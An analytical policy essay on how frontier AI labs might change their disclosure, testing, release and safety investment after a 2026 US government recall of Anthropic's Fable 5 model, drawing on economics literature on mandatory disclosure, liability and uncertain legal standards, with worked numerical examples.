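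Free Systems' more recent *Model Cards* index summarises what labs disclose about 28 models, half of which came out in July 2026 or later. It shows that labs are still publishing, but it does not measure whether they now reveal less. That would be hard to judge because, as Campsie and colleagues explain, labs test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

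Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. But that review concerned what companies promise to do. It also appeared less than four weeks after the recall, so much of the backsliding it found probably happened before the recall.

A better test would compare closed American models with open ones, which the August framework exempts. If labs with closed models began to disclose less about hacking than about, say, mathematics, and developers of open models did not, fear of intervention would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to account for other possible causes, including the break-ins and new reporting laws.

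### Hiding from rivals or from the government

Anything a lab tells the public also reaches its competitors, so labs have a reason for secrecy unrelated to recalls. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that labs could publish this figure for all their models right away. She notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have called for more openness. If labs still withhold the figure, they are continuing a practice that dates back to at least 2023.

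*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) looks at models that labs use for their own research and engineering. Details of how a lab divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release. News that a lab was shifting resources towards internal work might also push rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish summaries and share the sensitive details confidentially with regulators or trusted outside experts.

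Confidentiality works well if labs mainly fear their rivals, but less well if they fear the government. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing a high degree of autonomy could attract regulatory scrutiny, and that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a lab's practices concerning. A lab worried about a recall might therefore keep its public reports unchanged but tell officials less in private, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

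The encryption case is evidence to the contrary. The labs told the government months before they told the public, which suggests they were more worried about helping attackers or competitors than about alerting officials. But it is only one case, and it concerned research findings, not flaws in a product already earning money.

The recall may also have changed what labs are willing to share with business partners, since Amazon took the report on Fable 5's safeguards to the administration. A lab could respond by giving its partners less access or by asking them to report problems to it first. There is no public sign that Anthropic has ended Amazon's access, and the two companies have since worked together on the proposed scale for rating jailbreaks.

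## Do labs test less or later?

A lab can disclose only what it has found out, so one that fears intervention might test less. There is no public sign that leading labs have done this since June 2026. Anthropic has promised the government more access for testing, although it did so on the day Commerce lifted the export controls. But a lab could avoid finding problems in ways outsiders would struggle to detect.

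### Why a firm might choose not to know

A law that makes firms reveal their test results can discourage them from testing. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies this problem for tests that cost nothing. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) looks at sellers and buyers who must decide whether to gather information before a sale. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

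The reason is that customers are less suspicious of a silent firm when firms must publish their test results. They presume it has not tested and treat its product as average, whereas if disclosure were voluntary, they would suspect it might be hiding something.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have a risk of 0 or 100, and a lab's loss equals the risk that outsiders expect. Half the labs test. Without a duty to disclose, labs that find a risk of 100 stay silent, which raises the average risk among silent labs to about 67.

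| Rule | Average loss if the lab tests | Loss if it does not | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs must disclose results | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Labs may stay silent | 33 | 67 | 33 |

If a lab must disclose its test results, even a cheap test isn't worth running. If disclosure is voluntary, the lab gains from testing because it can publish good results and hide bad ones, and because labs that haven't tested look suspicious.

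More testing isn't always better for society. Shavell finds that firms gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, conclude instead that either rule can be better. They expect firms to test too little under a duty to disclose, because customers get part of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm's gain from testing is exactly half of society's.

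All this assumes that firms start with no idea how risky their own product is. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a homeowner who suspects that underground water is damaging the foundations. A survey would be most useful for the houses most likely to need repairs. But if owners must disclose the results, those with the worst houses skip the survey and hope that buyers will mistake their houses for better ones.

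A lab that suspects its safeguards are weak may have the same incentive. Acting on it would be harder to conceal, though, because there are only a few frontier labs and everyone expects them to test.

A firm also gains less from not knowing a risk if it has to pay for the harm anyway. Polinsky and Shavell show that when a firm is liable for all harm, however careful it was, voluntary and mandatory disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. By the same logic, a government that acts on what a model can do gives labs less reason to avoid testing than one that acts on what labs report.

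### How a recall changes the value of a test

Suppose a test costs a lab 1 and finds a serious flaw one time in five. Fixing the flaw costs 10, while leaving it in place costs 20 on average. The test is worth 0.2 × (20 − 10) − 1 = 1, so the lab should run it.

If finding a flaw also brings a 50% chance of a recall costing 30, the average cost of testing rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3, and the test is worth −2. The lab should then stop testing, even though the flaw is still worth fixing. The test loses its value once the chance of a recall passes one in six. A safe harbour, here a promise not to recall models whose flaws the lab has repaired, would make the test worth +1 again.

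The example so far assumes that only the lab's own test can lead to a recall. If outsiders might find the flaw too, not testing protects the lab less. Suppose an outsider's discovery also has a 50% chance of leading to a recall. The lab should then test if outsiders would find an untreated flaw more than two-thirds of the time. If an outsider's discovery always led to a recall, that threshold would fall to one-third.

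In these examples, strictness deters the lab from testing because a finding leads to a large average loss. A certain penalty of 15 for each flaw would have the same effect as a 50% chance of losing 30. Unpredictability matters more for when the lab tests, for the same reason that it can delay disclosure.

Uncertainty about how the government will respond to flaws can lead a lab to delay testing. Suppose a test is worth 1 to a lab and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. There is a 10% chance that the government will recall every model in which a lab finds such a flaw, a loss of 30 for the lab, and a 90% chance that it will leave repaired models alone. The expected loss from a recall is 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.6, so testing now is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The lab could instead wait until a rival reports a flaw, and test only if the rival goes unpunished. If the delay reduces the value of a test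 to 0.8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a certain penalty of 3 for each flaw, the expected loss would still be 0.6 and testing now would still be worth 0.4. But waiting would be worth only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the lab would test immediately.

The threat of a recall can also make labs test earlier. Before launch, the government has no product to recall, so the lab can fix a flaw at less risk. Once the model is earning money, the lab has more reason to stop looking for flaws. That would be dangerous because developers often discover unexpected abilities only after deployment, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes. Early testing still carries some risk for the lab, since officials can also ask it to limit a launch, as they did with GPT-5.6.

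### Rewarding firms for looking

A regulator could instead penalise firms less if they investigated carefully. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a firm that pays to gather evidence about a product until it decides to launch or abandon it. The regulator can penalise the firm only if the product causes harm, and a cap on liability keeps the penalty below the full damage.

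Suppose a launch earns the firm 10 and benefits society by 20, while an accident would cost society 1,000 but the firm at most 100. Without further evidence, the firm would gain on average from launching if the chance of an accident was below 10%, but society would gain only if it was below 2%. Poggi and Strulovici prove that even if the regulator always imposes the maximum penalty, the firm launches on weaker evidence of safety than it should.

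The proposed solution is to lower the penalty for firms that had stronger evidence of safety when they launched. Firms then keep testing, because that evidence would reduce their penalty if something went wrong. The regulator only needs to know what evidence the firm had gathered by launch, not what the firm suspected at the start.

In this model, firms with riskier products demand more evidence before launching, whereas in Bar-Gill and Porat, owners of bad houses avoid the survey. The difference depends partly on when the regulator can act. In one of Poggi and Strulovici's examples, the regulator charges a fee whether or not the product causes harm, and the riskier firm launches on less evidence than the safer one. The June order resembles that fee, because Anthropic knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm.

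Anthropic also seems to have received little leniency for its testing before the launch. It says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The testing didn't prevent a total shutdown, although it may have helped Anthropic get the controls lifted. If labs conclude that careful testing doesn't soften the government's response, they have one less reason to do it.

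Courts sometimes take the opposite approach and punish firms for not looking for dangers. Poggi and Strulovici cite a 2019 California case in which the paint maker Sherwin-Williams had to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint. In their account, the court reasoned that paint makers knew, or should have known, about the danger. A rule like this makes ignorance a poor defence, but it works only if the court can judge what a careful firm would have found.

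### Less visible ways to avoid bad news

A frontier lab that stopped testing altogether would attract attention. It could more easily weaken its tests in one of four ways:

- It could test later, when a launch date leaves little time to follow up a worrying result. The August framework may encourage this by accident, since officials asked to see models that are close to release.
- It could try less hard to draw out a dangerous ability. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the science of measuring such abilities as "nascent", so outsiders may not be able to tell a weak test from a weak model.
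- It could test a narrower range of abilities. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose how to test their own products, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate.
- It could hire testers who keep their results private, and publish only the favourable ones.

A lab that hires several testers and publishes only the best result can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If three testers work independently, the lab has a 66% chance of getting at least one clean report.

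Labs also have reasons to choose demanding tests. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi (2011) study firms that can have a product tested publicly before launch. They find that passing a tough test greatly improves customers' opinion of the product. A lab confident in its safeguards might therefore want the toughest tester it can find. But a tough test is easier to fail, and the risk of a recall makes failure more damaging without making a pass more valuable.

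Labs may also keep test results private for reasons other than fear of the government. Charnock and colleagues point out that labs may be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, partly because of the damage to their reputation. Ding (2026) models a competitive reason in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In this model, a lab's public warning about a dangerous ability helps defenders but is also a sign that the lab has made progress, which may lead a rival to speed up. The most advanced labs lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. If labs can also warn defenders confidentially, each public warning becomes less likely to make the rival speed up.

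Weaker or more private testing would therefore be hard to attribute to the recall. There seem to be no public figures on how much labs tested before and after June 2026.

### Outside testers and rivals

Outside testers can find flaws that a lab has missed or would rather not look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that they are more independent, and that they form a larger and more diverse group than a lab could hire. But they need access to the model and the developer's permission to test it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for independent testers, which would protect them from the labs. A lab that fears a recall wants protection from the government, and without it, a safe harbour for researchers could make the lab more nervous about outside testing.

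Inviting fewer outside testers would probably not have prevented the recall of Anthropic's model, because the technique Anthropic described was simple enough that an ordinary customer could have tried it after launch. Other labs might still see the case as a warning, since Anthropic invited extensive outside testing and then lost its model over a report by Amazon's researchers. But a lab that turns away testers who report to it first leaves more flaws to be found by people who may go straight to officials.

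Rivals may have the strongest motive to do so. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies firms that test one another's products in the hope of getting them blocked from sale. In 2002, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reportedly after a tip from a competitor. Sony lost $110 million in revenue.

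Competitors can be better than regulators at catching violations, because they have the equipment and know where problems are likely to be. Checking one computer for six banned substances could cost a regulator as much as $200,000. Plambeck and Taylor find that enforcement by competitors works best in industries with a moderate number of firms, strong brands and high-quality products. However, firms don't test weak competitors. If the government starts testing too, firms test each other less, so a small amount of government testing may not increase the total number of violations caught.

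Frontier labs meet some of these conditions. They are well known, have the right expertise, and can easily buy access to each other's hosted models. But in Plambeck and Taylor's model, a report leads to a ban only if the product breaks a standard and the regulator can confirm the violation. No published standard sets a minimum severity for jailbreaks, so a lab might hope to get a rival's model recalled over a minor one.

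Fear of retaliation may stop a lab from reporting a rival's flaw. Suppose a report has a 30% chance of causing a recall that would earn the lab 20 in extra sales, for an average gain of 6. If the rival responds with a report that is just as likely to succeed, and a recall would cost the lab 100, the lab loses 30 on average from the retaliation. If Anthropic is right that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, most labs would risk such a loss, though a company with no comparable model would not.

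The June recall isn't good evidence of rivals reporting each other, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. There is also no public evidence that labs have since begun reporting each other's jailbreaks to get models recalled.

### What labs have agreed to

Labs keep giving the government access to their models, which is the clearest evidence that they are not retreating from testing. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The agreements also cover testing after release and in classified settings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

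Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them. All of this happened before the recall, so we can learn little from it about how labs responded to the recall. The labs may have been trying to avoid something stricter, since news had broken the day before that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models.

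Labs often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions is a good way to find out what a model can do, but it can't show how well the public version's safeguards work. The agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part. A lab that fears a recall might worry about who sees the results, and respond by doing only the tests it has agreed to.

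Anthropic went further on June 30, promising the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators. It also said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its fixes for independent testing, and set aside a "significant" but unspecified amount of computing power for government research. It launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. A new team would monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

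These promises don't all look voluntary. Anthropic made them on the day Commerce lifted the controls, and Lutnick's letter lets the department reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments. But Anthropic says the promises build on nearly two years of testing with the government, so it might have offered some of them anyway. The extra early access and the faster reporting look most like conditions of clearance, since they address what officials had complained about. The HackerOne programme looks more voluntary, because the published summary of the letter doesn't mention it.

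The programme is also the best evidence against the prediction that labs will stop looking for flaws once a model is on sale. Anthropic is inviting outsiders to find the kind of problem that led to its recall. But the programme covers only cybersecurity, which officials already watch closely. Dranove and Jin describe research showing that firms required to disclose one aspect of quality invest in that aspect and neglect others. It would be better evidence of voluntary investment if labs tested more for dangers that the government has shown less interest in.

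## Do labs release abroad, skip countries or keep models in-house?

There is no public sign that a leading US lab has moved abroad, launched in another country first, or kept a finished model to itself because of what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. A lab that fears a recall could try these steps to put its models out of the government's reach, but most of them would not have protected Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter covered foreigners everywhere, including the company's own foreign staff.

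| Option | Main cost to the lab | Would it escape an order like the June letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the company | Finding new staff and computing power | Not for models made in the US, perhaps for later ones |
| Launch abroad first | US sales during the delay | No, because the letter covered foreign users |
| Skip a country | That country's sales | No, though it avoids that country's own regulator |
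| Publish the weights | Most income from hosting, and control over misuse | Yes, once people have copies |
| Use the model only in-house | All sales | Only partly, because the letter covered foreign staff |

### Leaving the United States

US export controls can still apply to an American-made model abroad. The German broadcaster DW cited a New York Times report that the June order could stop Anthropic's employees in Britain and Canada from using the models. Moving the company's headquarters to London would not have changed that. To avoid such an order, a lab would have to train new models abroad, and it would probably still need American-designed chips, which are also subject to export controls.

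It would also struggle to find enough computing power. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to DW. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity, but over five to seven years.

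Britain began courting Anthropic before the recall. The business news site PYMNTS cited a Financial Times report that officials expected to present their plans to Dario Amodei in late May. Their effort became more urgent after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If Anthropic now expands in Britain, the recall will be only one of several possible reasons.

Launching abroad first could increase the risk from an export-control letter, since such a letter restricts foreign access. A lab that fears one has more reason to launch at home, to users whose nationality it has checked. Commerce's partial clearance of Mythos 5 went only to US organisations, and Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify for early access under the new framework. The threat of export controls may therefore delay American models more for foreigners than for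 Americans.

### Skipping countries

Labs have held products back from some countries because of those countries' own regulators. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, after launching elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research group GovAI. It compares EU and UK release dates with US dates for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

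Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but European developers could build on the model from the day of the US launch.

GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. It apparently counted the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 cases. They attributed nine others mainly to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

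This method may overstate the role of regulation. Markeviciute (2026) points out in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly cite European rules when they delay products. A company might rather blame a regulator than admit that its product isn't ready. Still, 56 of 68 is a large majority, and a smaller majority would remain if a third of those attributions were wrong.

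Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. It affected images, audio and live video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but according to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that its enforcement could cause them later.

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the gap between them is evidence of how officials apply the law. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. Judith Arnal of the Centre for European Policy Studies argues similarly in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the UK quickly settled how Meta could train its generative model, while EU member states interpreted the same rules in contradictory ways. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap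 is due to strictness (aggressive enforcement) and how much to unpredictability (slow clarification).

Slow clarification of the rules can delay products even when the risk of a fine is far too small to make a lab give up on a market. EU law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide sales, so a lab with sales of 1,000 risks a fine of 40. Suppose a new voice feature would earn it 10 in Europe. Launching now is worth 10 − 40*p*, where *p* is the chance of the full fine, so a lab that has to decide once and for all should skip Europe only if *p* is above 25%. If the lab can instead wait three months for the regulator to say whether the feature is legal, and loses a quarter of the profit by waiting, then waiting is worth 7.5 × (1 − *p*). This is better than launching now once *p* is above about 8%.

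Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that regulators may have made the rules clearer, and that labs had become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere. It now thinks that US national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

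### When Italy suspended ChatGPT

Three years before the June recall, an order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country. On March 20, 2023, the Garante received a report of a data breach at ChatGPT that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. The order did not explicitly require a shutdown, but OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts. In both Italy and the United States, a company responded to a narrower order by switching off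 its product for everyone the order covered, and Anthropic switched its product off for everyone else too.

The Garante told OpenAI how to get back online. In its statement of April 12, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, it listed its conditions in public and set a deadline of April 30. OpenAI had to:

- explain its data processing to users before they signed up;
- base training on users' consent or on its own "legitimate interest", a recognised legal ground, instead of on its contract with them;
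- let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and object to the use of their data;
- ask users' ages immediately, and plan a proper age check for later in the year.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, four weeks after it went offline. Italy's action was about as sudden as the American one, but within two weeks OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do. This suggests that a surprise suspension doesn't have to drive a lab out of a country if the lab knows what it must do to return, though this is a single case and the changes cost OpenAI fairly little.

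The dispute also shows that where a company is legally based can matter. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* (Rijo, PPC Land) reports that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante had lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary. EU data protection law gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, but labs can't choose their regulator this way under American export controls.

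#### What the suspension cost Italy

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the suspension's effect on software developers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, comparing over 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users affiliated with an organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered. Other measures of output showed no significant change. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

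A year later, a larger version of the study replaced that result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before and after the suspension. It found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days after the suspension, perhaps because they had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

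Four days may be too short to see how a team's work suffers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the suspension. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what the four-day study found. The longer window makes this study the better guide to a recall that lasts weeks. But developers relied on AI far less in 2023 than they do now, so the figures probably understate the effect of a similar loss today.

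Share prices moved more during Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist returned about 9% less than those of less exposed companies. The gap was largest for small and new companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, and the exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

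Losing a chatbot for four weeks should barely reduce a company's long-term value. If the 9% effect is real, investors must have feared something longer-lasting, which Bertomeu and colleagues suggest was uncertainty about future data rules. The effect would then be evidence that a short recall can do lasting harm by making future recalls seem possible. But the estimate comes from one country in one month, and other news about these companies could have contributed to it.

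### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the only option that clearly makes a later recall ineffective. Publishing them would also let a lab avoid review before release, because the August framework reportedly exempts open models.

If a lab publishes a model openly, anyone with enough computers can sell it in competition with the lab. Suppose a hosted model would earn the lab 100, or 20 if the government recalls it, while an open version would earn 40 either way. Hosting earns 100 − 80*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a recall, so publishing earns more only if *p* is above 75%.

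In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* observed that leading US labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear rivals would use them for distillation (training one model to imitate another). It proposed that labs publish capable open models on a regular schedule in exchange for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Labs might need such an incentive, which suggests that the framework's exemption is not enough to make them publish.

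Whether society would gain if labs did publish is a separate question. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a lab that has already built an AI system useful for both attack and defence. Withholding the weights delays only people who can't get a similar system elsewhere. Sophisticated attackers may steal one or use a foreign equivalent, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software may have to wait.

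In the model, members of each group find a substitute at a constant rate *λ*, so the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute. Immediate release would therefore give access to a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

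Commey compares controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, and open weights with or without safeguards, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Commey does not conclude that labs should publish, because casual attackers have few other ways to get a powerful model and so gain nearly the full benefit of it from a release, and because society cannot undo a release that goes wrong.

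Early access helps only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the lab publishes. If defenders take six months on average and finish at a constant rate, their chance of finishing in time under Commey's baseline is about 35% with a three-month head start and 52% with a six-month one.

The lab in Commey's analysis cares about profit and some share of the harm its model causes. The threat of a recall that applies only to closed models makes keeping a model closed less profitable without changing the harm. It could therefore push a lab towards publishing a model that society would be better off keeping closed, although, judging by the earlier numbers, the threat would probably have to be severe.

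### Keeping a model in-house

A lab can't earn money from a model it never sells, but it can still use the model to write code and do research. Keeping the model in-house deprives users of the product and prevents outside testers from finding its flaws. Amazon's researchers could study Fable 5's safeguards only because they had access to the model.

A lab that sells a model can also use it for research, so the model's usefulness for research isn't by itself a reason to keep it in-house. In the earlier release example, launching costs 60 and the model earns 100, or 20 after a recall. If the model is also worth 30 as a research tool, and the lab gets that 30 whether or not it releases the model, it should still release whenever the chance of a recall is below 50%.

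That changes if a recall would also stop the research. The lab then loses 30 more from a recall, so it should release only if the chance of a recall is below about 36%. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff, which gave labs this kind of reason to keep models in-house, if they believe the government will leave unreleased models alone.

The August framework may add to the incentive to keep models in-house. Axios reported that labs would have to limit their employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. A lab that sends a model for review could lose part of the model's research value for a month. A lab with no plans to release the model can presumably avoid this.

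Labs have also compromised between full release and secrecy by offering some models only to selected organisations. According to GovAI, they did this with several models in the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. All of these came before the recall, so fear of another recall cannot explain these limited releases. Since June, the administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several other models, so a model may also be unreleased because the government asked the lab to hold it.

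### Where customers have gone

A nineteen-day recall costs a lab much more if its customers leave for good. The clearest sign of customers switching comes from Ramp, a payments company with data on more than 70,000 US businesses. By August, OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business spending, and Fable 5 had attracted less spending than expected (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*). The recall may have contributed, but OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.6 to everyone in July. Customers who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI still relied on a closed model under the same government.

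Changing models also takes work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working product in the past year. Of those respondents, 70% said the swap needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said it needed more than a month, and only 13% found it almost effortless. Many companies that started replacing Fable 5 on June 12 might therefore not have finished before it came back. The survey doesn't link the swaps to the recall, and companies may have switched because a better model appears every few months.

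Businesses have become more interested in open models since the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), which relays an Agence France-Presse report. Startups had built the restricted models into their products, and they could keep an open model. However, interest is weaker evidence than adoption, and price is another strong reason for the move towards Chinese open models. The Manhattan Institute says these models win "largely on price" because many companies host the same model and compete to sell it cheaply. It adds that American open releases are too irregular for developers to plan around.

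European governments reacted strongly to the shutdown, but they had already started to reduce their reliance on American technology. According to Nolan, the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft. The European Commission published its plan for technological independence on June 3, nine days before the letter to Anthropic. The plan would require only about a tenth of cloud contracts to meet a strong European standard, leaving American suppliers free to compete for the rest.

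## Do labs invest more in safety?

A lab that keeps selling its models in the United States can try to lower the risk of a recall by making them safer. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards after the June recall, partly to satisfy officials. But no lab appears to have published figures showing whether its total spending on safety has changed. In theory, the threat of a recall can raise that spending, divert it or end it, depending largely on how well labs can guess what officials want.

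### Guessing at a standard

Firms often have to decide how careful to be before they know how much care a court will expect. Craswell and Calfee (1986) studied this problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, and an earlier version, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics. Uncertainty about the legal standard weakens the incentive to take care because a careless firm might escape punishment, but it also strengthens that incentive because each extra bit of care makes punishment less likely.

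Suppose each unit of safety effort costs a lab 1, and a recall costs it 8. The government recalls any model that falls short of a safety standard. If the lab knows that the standard is 5 units of effort, it puts in 5, because spending 5 is better than losing 8.

Now suppose the lab knows only that the standard is somewhere between 3 and 7, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit of effort cuts the chance of a recall by 25 percentage points, which saves 2 on average and costs only 1, so the lab raises its effort to 7. If the standard could be anywhere from 0 to 10, each unit cuts the chance by only 10 points and saves 0.8, which is less than it costs, so the lab makes no effort and accepts the recall.

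| What the lab knows about the standard | Best effort | Average loss from recall | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| It is between 3 and 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| It is between 0 and 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Uncertainty raises safety effort until the range reaches 2 to 8, when eliminating the risk of a recall costs as much as the recall itself. With a wider range, labs stop making the effort. Real labs would probably not switch so abruptly, because safety tends to get more expensive as they do more of it, and they could choose an intermediate level of effort.

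The average standard and the cost of a recall are the same in all three cases. The lab cares only about its average costs and cannot wait, so this effect of unpredictability is separate from the value of waiting. Calfee and Craswell also show that firms may take too much care or too little even if officials are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Firms that dislike risk are more likely to take too much.

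Uncertainty also leaves the lab worse off, raising its costs from 5 to 7 or 8. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports the more general result that legal uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement.

A harsher penalty can restore the incentive. Economists traditionally advised dividing the harm by the chance of punishment, so that offenders who are less likely to be caught face a larger penalty. For a fixed penalty, Calfee and Craswell instead divide the extra harm from taking slightly less care by the resulting increase in the chance of punishment. If one unit less effort causes extra harm of 1.2 and raises the chance of a recall by 10 percentage points, the penalty should be 1.2 / 0.1 = 12. A lab facing the widest range in the table would then put in 10 units of effort instead of none.

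Labs overshoot the standard because the penalty for narrowly missing it is the same as for missing it completely. Suppose the penalty instead grew with the shortfall, at 1.6 per unit, so that a lab making no effort would still lose 8 if the standard was 5. The lab would make 5 units of effort if it knew the standard, 4.5 if the range was 3 to 7, and 3.75 if it was 0 to 10. Effort falls gradually as uncertainty grows, without overshooting or collapsing. Calfee and Craswell find a similar pattern when offenders pay only for the harm beyond what the standard allows. The June order was closer to an all-or-nothing penalty, since it took Fable 5 away from everyone over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

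The same uncertainty can affect two labs differently. Suppose a smaller lab pays 1.5 for each unit of effort. If the standard is known to be 5, it complies at a cost of 7.5. If the standard could be anywhere from 3 to 7, reaching 7 would cost it 10.5, so it gives up, while the larger lab raises its effort from 5 to 7. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* that such differences can be useful, because a single known standard makes firms with very different costs take the same care, while uncertainty leads those with lower costs to take more. This argument is less reassuring for frontier AI, because a lab that finds safety expensive may have a model just as dangerous as its rivals'.

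### When recalls ignore safety

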